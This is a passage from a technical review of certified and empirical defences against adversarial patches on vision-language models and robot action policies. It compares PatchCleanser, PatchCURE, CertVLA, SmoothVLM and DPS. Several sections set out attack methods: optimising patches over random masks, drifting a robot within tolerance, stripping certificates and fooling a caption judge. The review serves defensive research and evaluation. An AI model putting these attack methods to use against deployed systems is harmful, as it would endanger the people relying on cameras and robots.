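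CertMask also uses more queries than PatchCleanser in this setting, even though it runs in a single round. It uses 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 single- and double-mask views.

### Masking inside the model: PatchCURE

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps PatchCleanser's two-round proof but applies the masks partway through the network. The early layers run once, and only the later layers run again for each mask. The later the masks are applied, the less computation the system repeats.

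In each layer of an ordinary vision transformer, every tile can exchange information with every other tile. A patch on one tile can therefore alter all the internal features after a single layer, leaving no clean region to keep. PatchCURE restricts the early layers so that tiles exchange information only within small groups.

In one version, the network divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of tiles and groups them into strips two tiles, or 32 pixels, wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, which contain 56 of the 196 tiles. Before masking, the features of the other 140 tiles are the same as on the clean image, so the two-round proof applies to the features instead of the pixels.

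The table compares methods on ImageNet with one 32 × 32 patch, using the figures that Xiang and colleagues collected in the PatchCURE study. The speeds are for one graphics card. PatchCleanser does slightly worse here than in its original tests because this version had less training data.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
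| Levine and Feizi's strips | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| Strips with a vision transformer | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, masks after 6 of 12 layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks after all 12 layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

PatchCURE's fastest version runs almost as quickly as the undefended model but certifies 17 percentage points fewer images than PatchCleanser. Most of this loss seems to come from the coarse strips. With the same strip layout, masking the input pixels gave a certified accuracy of 47.8%, only 3.6 points more than masking after the last layer. A version with groups of 2 × 2 tiles and masks at the input certified 61.6% at 2.0 images per second.

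A defender who can only send images to a commercial VLM can't use PatchCURE, because it requires them to access the model's internal layers and to modify and retrain its encoder. With an open VLM, the defender would have to change the visual encoder and then measure how well the language model works with it.

### Images with several labels: PatchDEMUX

Many VLM applications require several facts about an image. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends the proof to classifiers that list all the objects in a picture. It treats each object type as a separate yes/no question, such as "Is there a bicycle?", and applies PatchCleanser to each. The same masked views can be used for all the questions, since one run of the classifier gives an answer for every object type.

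The certificate then gives a minimum number of objects that the classifier will still find under attack, a maximum number that it will miss, and a maximum number that it will wrongly report. Jacob and colleagues tighten these bounds using the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a patch at the bottom left could hide a dog and a bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. Each of the three is vulnerable on its own, but no single patch can hide them all, so the classifier will still find at least one.

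The PatchDEMUX experiments used 36 masks and a patch covering 2% of the image. They measured average precision, which summarises the balance between missed objects and false reports. On MS-COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 object types, average precision on clean images was 85.3%, compared with 91.1% without the defence. The certified minimum was 41.8%, or 44.9% with the location argument. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object types, clean average precision was 92.6% and the certified minimum was 56.0%.

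Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 16 lowered average precision on MS-COCO by at most two points. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap between clean and certified results to small objects, which a mask can easily hide.

### Patch size, shape and number

A patch slightly larger than the defence was designed for can remove the whole guarantee, as *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) describes for PatchGuard, an earlier defence. Assuming a larger patch is safer, but it requires larger masks, so fewer images can be certified. When Xiang and colleagues overestimated the area of a 32 × 32 patch by a factor of four, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy barely changed, but its certified accuracy declined.

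A square mask also covers any shape that fits inside the planned square, such as a round sticker, but not a long, thin strip with the same area as the square. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues combined masks for six shapes, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch to 49.8% for all these rectangles.

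Defending against several patches requires combinations of masks. For two patches, the first round has to include every pair of masks so that at least one view hides both patches, and the proof requires the model to be right under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 basic masks, there are 58,905 sets of four. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 500 photographs against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Two patches are also much harder for Levine and Feizi's counting method. In the earlier example, they could influence 100 strips, so the leading label would need a margin of more than 200 out of 224.

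### Answers that depend on a small region

A certificate is impossible when one mask hides all the evidence for the correct answer. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was generally higher for photographs of large objects and varied widely between categories. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of African hunting dogs but only 4% of those labelled "screen".

This limit affects the loading-bay camera even without an attacker. Suppose a pallet no larger than 50 × 50 pixels blocks the bay. At least one of the 79-pixel masks hides it completely, and the model correctly answers "clear" from what remains visible. If the model answers "not clear" for the other views, PatchCleanser tests the minority answer by adding second masks to that view. The first mask still hides the pallet, so all the answers are "clear" and PatchCleanser returns the wrong answer.

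A better algorithm can't avoid this conflict if it has to recover an answer. A photograph of the empty bay and an otherwise identical one with the pallet differ only within a 50 × 50 region, so the second is also a permitted patch attack on the first. If a certificate guarantees the answer "clear" for the empty bay under every such patch, the system must also answer "clear" when the pallet is real.

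Detection avoids this error, because the system can raise an alert in both cases and someone can check. An alert is therefore often more useful than a certified answer for safety questions about small objects. If the system has to answer automatically, the defender needs a higher image resolution, a closer camera or a smaller permitted patch, so that the objects that matter are too large for the masks to hide.

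PatchCleanser's proof also requires answers to agree exactly. This works when the answers are "clear" or "not clear", but not when they are captions or robot movements. For these, *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact agreement with a measured tolerance.

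## Extending the proof from labels to free text and robot actions

PatchCleanser's two-mask proof works for any model that gives identical images identical labels and gives the correct label under every pair of masks. A VLM can therefore replace the image classifier if its output is one of a fixed list of labels, such as "yes" and "no", the letters of a multiple-choice question, or "harmful" and "harmless".

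The certificate then covers the VLM, the question and the program that reads the answer as one unit. The question must be the same in every query, and the attacker must not be able to change it. The VLM's output must be deterministic, and the program needs a label such as "invalid" for outputs not on the list. The certified accuracies in the previous section don't carry over, because they were measured on image classifiers, some of which were trained on masked pictures. A defender has to measure how often the VLM stays correct under all pairs of masks.

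A VLM that reasons in writing before it answers can also produce a label. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) trains medical VLMs to write their reasoning and final answer in separate fields, so that a program can extract the answer. It then uses randomised smoothing to certify the extracted answer against small full-image perturbations, not patches. The reasoning can still change, so a doctor who relies on it has no guarantee. The main reported result, 84.45% accuracy under attack compared with about 25% for ordinary fine-tuning, was measured against one attack method and is not certified.

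### Why sentences rarely match

If the vocabulary has $T$ tokens and an answer can be $L$ tokens long, there are $T^L$ possible answers. Seferis and colleagues point out that treating each one as a separate label makes smoothing useless. With a 32,000-token vocabulary and a 20-token caption, there are about $10^{90}$ labels, and two masked views of the same scene will seldom get the same label.

A defender could instead apply the proof one token at a time. Choosing the next token is a classification problem in which the text so far is part of the question. If the model picks the right token under every pair of masks at every step, the attacked image produces the same caption as the clean one. But this requirement applies even at steps where "a" and "the" would do equally well. If each token met it 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of 20-token captions would meet it at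 every step. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists token-by-token generation among the parts of a VLM that remain difficult to certify end to end.

### One question as multiple choice and as a caption

Suppose a van fills so much of the loading bay that no two 79-pixel masks can hide it. The system asks, "What is in the bay? (A) nothing, (B) a pallet, (C) a vehicle", and the VLM answers C on the clean image under every pair of masks. An attacker adds a patch that makes it answer A in 35 of the 36 single-mask views. The remaining view hides the patch, so the VLM answers C, and it still answers C whichever second mask is added. PatchCleanser returns C, and would do the same for any other patch within the size limit.

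Now suppose the system asks for a description. Depending on what the masks hide, the model describes the clean views as "a white van with its rear doors open", "a white van" and "a delivery van beside some boxes". All three captions are correct but worded differently, so the defender needs a judge to decide whether two captions agree.

One possible rule accepts a caption from a single-mask view if the judge finds that it agrees with the caption produced under every second mask. At least one second mask hides the patch, so any accepted caption agrees with a caption that the attacker could not influence. This proof is valid, but only for agreement as the judge measures it.

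The accepted caption may come from a view in which the patch is visible. Suppose the patch makes the VLM write "a white van with its rear doors closed". The second mask that hides the patch also hides the doors, so the VLM writes "a white van" for that view. A judge that ignores omissions accepts the pair, and the false detail ends up in a certified caption. The attacker could add anything that the clean caption doesn't contradict, such as "the bay is safe to enter". A judge that counts omissions as disagreements would block this but also reject most correct captions, because every mask removes some details.

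Labels avoid this problem because two labels that both equal a third must equal each other. Captions can contradict each other even when both are compatible with a third. For example, "doors open" and "doors closed" are both compatible with "a white van".

The judge's mistakes also matter more here than in a majority vote, which can tolerate some errors, because the two-mask condition requires all 666 views to pass. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of good answers, independently, only about one image in 800 would pass. At an error rate of 0.1%, about half would. Wrongly accepting a bad answer is worse, because it can make a certificate false. The judge reads text that the attacker may have influenced, and a caption that makes it reply "same" every time would pass every comparison.

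Seferis and colleagues' correction for judge errors helps only if the maximum error rate it assumes also holds on attacked images.

A harm classifier labels each caption separately, so the system doesn't have to compare captions with each other. The two-mask proof then applies exactly to the final harm label, but it doesn't cover the caption the system returns.

A better solution for the loading bay is to replace the caption with a few fixed questions, such as "Is there a vehicle?" and "Are its doors open?", and certify each answer separately. PatchDEMUX does much the same for lists of objects. The system can use a template to write its description from the certified answers.

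Defences without certificates also treat labels and text differently. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) reword a question several ways, split the rewordings into simpler questions, and put these to a VLM. They take a vote when the possible answers form a fixed list, but for captions they have a language model write a summary. They designed the method for small full-image perturbations. It could not support a mask certificate, because every query includes the whole image and therefore the whole patch.

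### Smoothing certificates for VLMs

Researchers have extended randomised smoothing to VLMs in several ways, but the resulting certificates cover small full-image perturbations and not patches.

The earliest of these works concerns CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of written labels such as "a picture of a ship". Certifying an image takes many thousands of noisy copies, and normally has to start again whenever the user changes the labels. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Nirala, Joshi and colleagues store the embeddings of the noisy copies, which don't depend on the labels, so they can certify new labels 46 times faster. Replacing the stored embeddings with a fitted normal distribution is 137 times faster but gives no proof. A defender could store the embeddings of masked images in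 the same way, but in a VLM that generates text, the language model would still have to run again for every new question.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the encoder's output itself. Their smoothed encoder averages the embeddings of many noisy copies. Let $S$ be the average similarity between those embeddings and the clean one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean length of at most $r$, the cosine similarity between the smoothed embedding of the attacked image and the original clean embedding is at least

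$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $S = 0.95$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, this is 0.75.

The bound gives certificates for classification and retrieval, where the result depends directly on similarity. It doesn't certify generated text, because a language model may turn two similar embeddings into different words, and Xia and colleagues only test that text against attacks. The radii are also tiny compared with the change a patch can make. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius that guarantees a similarity of 0.5 for CLIP was 0.455, even with extra trained modules to reduce the effect of the noise, which is less than the change needed to turn a single pixel from black to white.

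Delattre and colleagues certify LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that labels a picture and its prompt together as safe or unsafe. On 100 examples in which neither the picture nor the prompt was unsafe alone, the average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token to the prompt. The guarantee is only that an "unsafe" verdict stays "unsafe".

It also depends on a cautious rule that flags an input if the probability of an "unsafe" verdict under noise exceeds 0.0046%. When Delattre and colleagues attacked the filter at the certified limits, they raised the average probability of a "safe" verdict to about 74%. The rule still flagged the inputs, but a majority vote would have passed many of them.

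The table compares these certificates with two that cover patches, both of which the rest of this section examines.

| Work | What the certificate protects | Changes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nirala and colleagues | CLIP's label for an image | Small, across the whole image |
| Xia and colleagues | Similarity of embeddings, and labels or search results based on it | Small, across the whole image |
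| Seferis and colleagues | A harm verdict, a robot command from a fixed list, or a group of equivalent answers | Small, across the whole image |
| Pramana and colleagues | The final answer to a medical question | Small, across the whole image |
| Delattre and colleagues | An "unsafe" verdict | Small, across the whole image, plus a few prompt tokens |
| *MRCert* | An image classifier's label | One patch of limited size |
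| Lu and colleagues | Closeness of a robot's action to an attack-free prediction | One patch of limited size |

### CertVLA's test for robot actions

A robot that chooses from commands such as "gripper open" and "base forward" already outputs labels. Many recent VLAs instead output a chunk of future movements, each described by several numbers. The robot carries out the first few movements, then queries the policy again. Two good chunks will almost never match exactly, but the distance between them is easier to measure than the distance between two captions.

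CertVLA, Lu and colleagues' method, follows the rule described above for captions but replaces the judge with a numerical distance. It uses a covering mask set and treats each single-mask prediction $A_i$ as a candidate action, called an anchor. Adding a second mask $j$ gives another prediction, $A_{i,j}$. The distance $d(A_{i,j}, A_i)$ is the average difference between the two predictions over all coordinates of the movements to be executed. CertVLA divides each difference by the largest possible difference for that coordinate, so the distance lies between 0 and 1.

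The method has two preparatory steps, which use clean episodes (complete attempts at a task with no attack), and one step at run time.

1. Set a scale for each pair of masks. Record the distance for each ordered pair over many clean queries and take the 95th percentile, $Q_{i,j}$. A pair that often hides the gripper will probably need a larger allowance than one that hides a blank wall.

2. Calibrate one threshold, $\tau$, on a separate set of clean episodes. The score of episode $e$ is

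$$S_e = \max_{q}\, \min_{i}\, \max_{j}\, \frac{d(A_{q,i,j}, A_{q,i})}{Q_{i,j}}$$

where $q$ runs over the policy queries. (A tiny constant added to $Q_{i,j}$ prevents division by zero.) For each query, the formula finds the anchor with the smallest worst-case disagreement, then takes the worst query in the episode. With $n$ scores in ascending order, $\tau$ is the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. This is conformal calibration, which guarantees that a new clean episode passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the calibration episodes.

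3. At each query, try the anchors in turn. Return the first one whose distance is at most $\tau Q_{i,j}$ for every second mask $j$, and flag the action as certified. If no anchor passes, execute the one with the smallest disagreement found so far and flag it as uncertified.

For example, if $Q_{i,j} = 0.02$ and $\tau = 1.5$, the allowed distance is 0.03. Because this is an average, the error in a single coordinate can be larger. With seven coordinates, one could be off by 21% of its largest possible deviation throughout if the other six matched.

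### What CertVLA proves

As in PatchCleanser's proof, some second mask $j^*$ hides the patch, so $A_{i,j^*}$ is the same as without the attack. An accepted anchor has passed the check against every second mask, including $j^*$, so it lies within the tolerance of an attack-free prediction, even if the patch was visible when the policy produced the anchor. The proof holds for any patch content and for an attacker who knows the whole defence.

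Lu and colleagues prove that if every query in an episode passes, every executed chunk lies within tolerance of an attack-free prediction, even if the patch moves between queries. Each attack-free prediction is for the state the robot has actually reached, so the robot may still follow a different path than it would have without an attack. For example, an attacker could use the tolerance to push the arm slightly to the left at every query, and each action would still pass. The policy might correct the drift at the next query, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

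Guaranteeing task success therefore requires a further assumption, which Lu and colleagues call dual-mask rollout correctness. It states that an episode succeeds whenever all its actions stay within tolerance of some attack-free, double-masked prediction. Under this assumption, every certified episode succeeds. But a finite number of trials can't establish the assumption, because it covers every path the robot could take within the tolerances. PatchCleanser's two-mask condition is much easier to check, because it takes 666 queries per labelled image.

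The proof also requires identical inputs to produce identical actions. π0 and π0.5 generate actions from random noise, so a defender has to fix that noise across the views being compared. If two cameras both see the patch, it usually appears at different positions in their images, and a single entry in the mask set has to hide it in both. The set would therefore need an entry for every pair of positions. Lu and colleagues don't specify in their definitions how their masks handle this case, so a defender with two cameras should work this out before relying on the theorem.

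### Results in simulation and on a robot

Lu and colleagues tested four policies on four suites of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. They used patch attacks from earlier work and attacks that put an adversarial texture on an object's surface. "Defended" is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task, and "certified" is the share in which every query also passed.

| Policy | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
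|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with double masks | 94% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The certified column counts episodes where the task succeeded against particular attacks and the theorem guarantees that predictions stay close to the attack-free ones, so it doesn't show provable task success. These main results also omit success rates without the defence, so they don't show how much of the 94% the defence restored.

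Results differed widely between suites, which the averages don't show. Under patch attacks, π0 completed 82% of the tasks about spatial relations, but only 36% were both completed and certified. Under texture attacks, OpenVLA-OFT completed 88% to 94% of tasks in three suites but only 40% in the suite of long, multi-stage tasks.

All these results use $\alpha = 0.5$, which permits CertVLA to reject half of all clean episodes. A smaller $\alpha$ would reject fewer, but it would raise $\tau$ and so accept actions further from the attack-free prediction. A high certified rate can therefore reflect either a stable policy or a loose tolerance, so defenders should report the allowed distances alongside it. PatchCleanser has no such setting because its labels have to match exactly.

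The 94% certified rate is surprising at this setting. Unless many calibration scores are tied, about half of new clean episodes should fail the test, yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's attacked episodes passed it. Ties could explain this, or the defended robot may execute masked predictions and so reach different states from those in the calibration episodes, which would break the assumption that the conditions match. A defender should measure how often the flag appears on new clean episodes instead of inferring it from $\alpha$.

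The real-robot test used π0.5 to control one arm of a two-armed Piper robot in a pick-and-place task, with ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with a patch and no defence, and 60% with a patch and the defence. In 30% of trials, it succeeded and every query passed. The improvement from 40% to 60% is only two trials, and with ten successes across these twenty trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two-thirds of the time. The experiment shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but it is too small to show that the defence helps.

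### Run-time flags and certified accuracy

A defender computes PatchCleanser's certified accuracy in advance on clean images, so it can't show whether a new image is safe. CertVLA instead issues its flag for the observation it has just received, which may already contain a patch. If the flag is present, the guarantee applies to the action the robot is about to take.

The attacker may still be able to remove the flag. A strong patch can cause every anchor in which it is visible to fail, leaving only the anchors whose masks hide it. The patch can't affect those anchors, but they may fail anyway, for example because the mask also hides the object the robot is about to grasp. Calibration requires only one anchor to pass on clean episodes, and it need not be one that hides the patch. An attacker who finds a patch position where the hiding anchors fail can therefore remove the certificate without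 contradicting any theorem. CertVLA's certified rates were measured against the attacks tested, and a better attack could lower them, possibly to zero.

Requiring every anchor to pass on a given clean observation would prevent this. An anchor that hides the patch must then also pass under attack, because all its predictions are unchanged, so a flag is certain for that query. This condition is much harder to meet, since it fails if any mask hides something important.

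*MRCert* studies the same problem for image classifiers. A natural run-time version of PatchCleanser's check would certify a received image if every double-masked view gives the same label as the unmasked image. *MRCert* proves that if a patch added to a certified image changes its unmasked label, this check can't certify the patched image, because the view that hides the patch still gives the original label.

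MRCert's own rule can also certify an image if one single-mask view keeps its label no matter which three further masks are added. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches, it returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images that the attack made the undefended model misclassify. PatchCURE, with the simpler check, certified none of them.

A defender can also count in advance how often an attacker cannot remove the certificate. If a clean image keeps its correct label under every combination of four masks, every permitted patched version gets both the correct label and a certificate. This held for 38.7% of ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches and 15.6% with 32-pixel patches. The ordinary certified accuracies, which guarantee only the correct label, were 57.8% and 39.5%. Four of the loading-bay camera's 79-pixel masks could cover almost half the picture.

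A defender who uses run-time flags must also decide what to do when a flag is missing. The loading-bay system can send the image to a person. CertVLA, as published, executes its uncertified fallback and continues, so nobody knows whether the whole episode is certified until it ends. Stopping at the first uncertified query would keep every executed action within the guarantee, but it would let an attacker halt the robot with a patch.

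## Testing against informed attackers and reading conflicting results

The proofs for PatchCleanser and CertVLA hold even if the attacker knows the whole defence. SmoothVLM and DPS have no such proof, so the only way to learn how well they resist an informed attacker is to try to break them. Few researchers have tried. The two studies that compare SmoothVLM with DPS rank them in opposite orders.

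### Optimising a patch over random masks

An attacker who ignores the defence computes a patch for one fixed picture. Let $x_P$ be the image with patch $P$ in place, $F$ the VLM and $y^*$ the attacker's target. The attacker changes the pixels of $P$ step by step to lower $\ell(F(x_P), y^*)$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from the target. SmoothVLM then blacks out some of the pixels that this calculation relied on. A failed attack shows only that a patch made for one picture doesn't work on a slightly different one.

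An attacker who expects the masks can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker now lowers the average loss over random masks $t$:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell(F(t(x_P)),\, y^*)\big]$$

The attacker can't compute this average exactly because there are far too many possible masks. Instead, at each step, the attacker draws $K$ masks, works out which pixel changes would lower the loss for each one, and averages the results. The random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so using 25 masks per step instead of one cuts the error to a fifth but takes 25 times as much computation.

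An attacker can defeat SmoothVLM without predicting its random masks, because the patch only has to work in most views. Suppose expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the share of views in which the patch works from 5% to 60%. A vote over ten views, with ties going to the defender, then fails 63% of the time instead of about three times in a million.

### SmoothVLM's own adaptive test

Sun and colleagues ran such a test with an attacker who knows that the defence masks random pixels and optimises the patch over those masks. Their loss curves are for the embedding attack, which needs a distance below 0.4 to succeed. After 8,000 steps (about 50 minutes on one A100 graphics card), optimising over the masks had not brought the distance down to 0.4. They describe the attack success rates (ASRs) as "extremely low".

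They attribute this to the difficulty of the attacker's task. An attacker of an image classifier has to change one output, whereas an attacker of a VLM has to control a whole sequence of words or, in the embedding attack, bring 576 embeddings close to their targets at once. The attack that optimises the output text directly already takes about 8,000 steps and half an hour, and they expect EOT to multiply the work by at least ten, which they call intractable.

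Neither argument is convincing. The ordinary attack also has to control a sequence of words or 576 embeddings, and it succeeded on all 300 images in their test set, so either the masks or the way they ran the optimisation must have stopped the adaptive attack. The computing time is also practical, since ten times half an hour is five hours on one graphics card, and someone who wants to print a patch and leave it on a wall for months can wait that long.

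Attackers can also avoid computing gradients through the whole model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack that works through the visual encoder alone. It used much less memory and computing time and was still effective on several models.

Several details of the test also make its result hard to interpret:

- Sun and colleagues do not state how many masks they drew per step. Fifty minutes is less than twice the half hour they give for an ordinary attack, which suggests a small number, although the two timings may come from different set-ups.
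- In their formula, the masks cover only the patch, while the real defence masks the whole image. An informed attacker would optimise against the real one.
- The threshold of 0.4 comes from attacks on unmasked images. Black pixels shift the embeddings of any picture, so even a masked copy of the target image might be more than 0.4 away from the original while the VLM still describes it correctly. Measuring that distance would show whether 0.4 is the right threshold under masking.
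- They give the input size as 224 × 224 pixels, but 576 tiles of 14 × 14 pixels need an image of 336 × 336. Anyone repeating the test has to settle which size to use.

Their limitations section is also hard to reconcile with their explanation that long outputs make adaptive attacks impractical. They attribute SmoothVLM's weakness against full-image perturbations to adaptive versions of those attacks, which they call "extremely challenging to tackle". But a full-image attacker has to control the same sequence of words, so if that explanation were right, long outputs should protect SmoothVLM here too.

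### A strong defence or a weak attack

When an optimisation fails, either no patch of that size survives the masks or one exists and the search missed it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have often broken randomised defences with EOT. Two cases from earlier sections show how misleading a first test can be. SmoothLLM did far worse once Chen, Wei and colleagues searched against the complete defended system, and Kadvil and colleagues found that cropping gave no protection against a perturbation optimised over crops.

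More recent results on VLMs are mixed. Yang and colleagues compute their full-image perturbation on six versions of the picture at every step: the original and copies that they scale, rotate, brighten, blur or add noise to. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on the models they used to compute it, so averaging over several versions of an image is feasible for models that generate text. But rotating the finished pictures by a random angle of up to 15 degrees lowered the average ASR on the same models to 22%, even though the attack had been computed partly on rotated copies. EOT evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to random changes.

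In the SmoothShift study, Chen and colleagues also attacked their own blurring and shifting defence with EOT and a method for approximating gradients through steps that have none. They report that the defended model still did better than an undefended one. This is a modest claim, because it could be true even if the attack removed most of the defence's benefit.

Sun and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because it shows only that one search with one budget failed. A few checks would make a failed search more informative.

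The simplest check is to enlarge the patch until it covers the whole image. The attacker can then paste in the target picture itself, which should survive 10% masking without any optimisation, so a search that still fails at this size is broken. Starting the search from a small copy of the target picture, or from printed words, tests whether a poor starting point caused the failure. The tester can also lower the masking rate towards zero, where the attack should regain its full success rate, and raise $K$ and the number of steps until the ASR stops rising. If the loss is still falling at the last step, the search needed more steps.

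### Two studies with opposite rankings

Zhou and colleagues, who developed DPS, compared it with SmoothVLM in 2025. Yang and colleagues tested both defences in 2026 against CrossMPI, their full-image attack. In one test, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the attack is meant to make the VLM name a sheep instead.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Mostly readable text, plus some naturally misleading scenes | Faint changes across the whole image, averaging at most 16 steps out of 255 |
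| Models | Qwen-VL-Plus, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | MiniGPT-4 (two versions), InstructBLIP, BLIP-2, BLIVA |
| SmoothVLM settings | 10 views, 20% of pixels changed | 5 views, 20% of pixels masked |
| ASR with SmoothVLM | 91%, 76% and 88%, averages for the three models | 0% to 10.8% |
| ASR with DPS | 31%, 39% and 39% | 0% to 82.5% |

In Yang and colleagues' main results, SmoothVLM is below 10% in every case and DPS reaches up to 71.8%. The ranges in the table are slightly wider because they include results from the paper's appendix, which repeats the tests with attacks computed on two other models.

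Many of the tests attack one model with a perturbation computed on another, and some of these attacks often fail even without a defence. The fairest comparison is on the models used to compute the attack, where the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence was 96% to 100%. The next table averages the results over three such models and three datasets.

| Defence | Average ASR | Similar change included when computing the attack? |
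|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | |
| DPS | 51% | No crops, but some scaling |
| Random rotation | 22% | Yes |
| Random resizing and padding | 19% | Yes, scaling |
| JPEG compression | 17% | No, but blurring |
| SmoothVLM | 3% | No |

The attacks that still count as successful against SmoothVLM may not owe their success to the perturbation. On TextVQA, where the attacker wants the model to name a phone, the attack success rate on InstructBLIP with SmoothVLM was 8.8%, 9.8% or 10.8%, depending on which model Yang and colleagues had used to compute the perturbation. Without a defence, the same three attacks succeeded 73%, 82% and 100% of the time. If the attacks still worked under the masks, the strongest should have a clearly higher success rate than the others. The nearly constant rate looks more like how often InstructBLIP mentions a phone when given masked pictures, even without an attack. Running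 SmoothVLM on masked pictures without the attack would settle this.

### What could explain the reversal

The most obvious difference is the kind of attack. Printed letters should survive random masking better than a finely tuned pattern, for the reasons given in the section on SmoothVLM. Zhou and colleagues' open-model results fit this well. They also tested MLLM-Protector, which rewrites harmful answers. It has little effect on an answer that names the wrong cat breed, so it can serve as a rough baseline for no defence.

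| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | MLLM-Protector | SmoothVLM | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (handwritten labels) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Self-Gen (false captions) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| MultiTrust (misleading scenes) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

SmoothVLM had almost no effect here. DPS also looks somewhat less impressive on this model in the same comparison, because the baseline is around 0.7, not 1.

But the kind of attack can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues also tested optimised noise. On their jailbreak images with this noise, the ASRs with SmoothVLM were 0.61, 0.39 and 0.23 on the three commercial models, lower than on misleading images but much higher than in Yang and colleagues' tests. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the ASR was 0.97. DPS did better than SmoothVLM on all four models, so the ranking did not reverse under noise.

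In a jailbreak test, however, the user's question may already invite a harmful answer, and blacking out pixels doesn't change the question. DPS also had a safety prompt in these tests, while SmoothVLM did not. On Qwen-VL-Plus, the safety prompt without any crops gave an ASR of 0.25 on the noisy images, compared with 0.19 for DPS and 0.61 for SmoothVLM. Most of DPS's advantage in that test therefore came from the prompt.

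Using an open model rather than a commercial one is not enough to reverse the ranking, because DPS still beat SmoothVLM on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which is open. The model's size and age could still matter. DPS requires a model to weigh several text summaries against a picture, and MiniGPT-4 may be bad at this, but nobody has tested this directly.

A third study supports half of Yang and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues tested DPS on LLaVA-1.5-7B, another small open model, against full-image perturbations that did not take the defence into account. They averaged the model's task scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. With pixel changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, the model scored 24.2 with DPS and 25.4 without it. With changes of up to 4 steps, it scored 16.2 either way. Some simple defences helped a great deal in the same test. Total variation minimisation, a kind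 of smoothing, raised the score to 63.7 at the smaller perturbation size.

This failure is unsurprising given how DPS works. A full-image perturbation is present in every crop and again in the final query, so the model never gets a clean view, and the defense depends on cropping and rescaling to disturb the pattern. But Chen and colleagues' test can't separate this cause from the limits of a small model, because both apply to LLaVA-1.5.

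Yang and colleagues also did not include masked versions of the image when they computed the attack, which may have made SmoothVLM look more effective than it is. Their results support this explanation only weakly, because the attack survived JPEG compression, which they also left out, almost as often as it survived rotation, which they included. Recomputing the attack with randomly masked versions added would test the explanation properly.

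Finally, the two studies may have measured different outcomes and run different versions of the defense. Zhou and colleagues' judge checks whether an answer is correct, while Yang and colleagues count how often the model follows the attacker's task. Zhou and colleagues also describe SmoothVLM as adding random noise, but the original method masks pixels. Neither study explains how it took a majority vote over free-text answers.

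The evidence is fairly good that SmoothVLM does little against readable text and that DPS does little to protect small open models against full-image noise. The effects of model size, masks in the attack and scoring are still conjecture. Running both defences on the same models, with both kinds of attack and one scoring rule, would separate these effects.

### The patch that neither study tested

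SmoothVLM is meant to stop an optimised patch in a bounded region, but neither comparison includes such a patch. Yang and colleagues tested readable instructions pasted into pictures, but these succeeded only 1.6% of the time on their undefended models, so the test could not show whether a defence works against text.

Ai and colleagues come closer, with optimised changes in up to four tiles, although they cap the change at each pixel. They tested their attack against what they call "simple smoothing", which lowered the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's text only from 0.835 to 0.748 on BLIP-2 and from 0.831 to 0.772 on LLaVA-1.5. Clean pictures score about 0.45, so relative to that baseline the attack kept roughly 75% to 85% of its effect on the three models tested. Smoothing differs from random masking followed by a vote, but the result is a reason not to assume that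 every optimised local pattern is fragile. Ai and colleagues build their patterns by trying many small random changes, which may favour patterns that tolerate some damage.

These tests also provide little evidence about current commercial models, because the newest ones that Zhou and colleagues and Ai and colleagues used date from 2024. Jia and colleagues attacked 2026 models, but without either defence and only with full-image perturbations. Neither ranking necessarily holds for 2026 models.

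### How useless answers produce a low attack success rate

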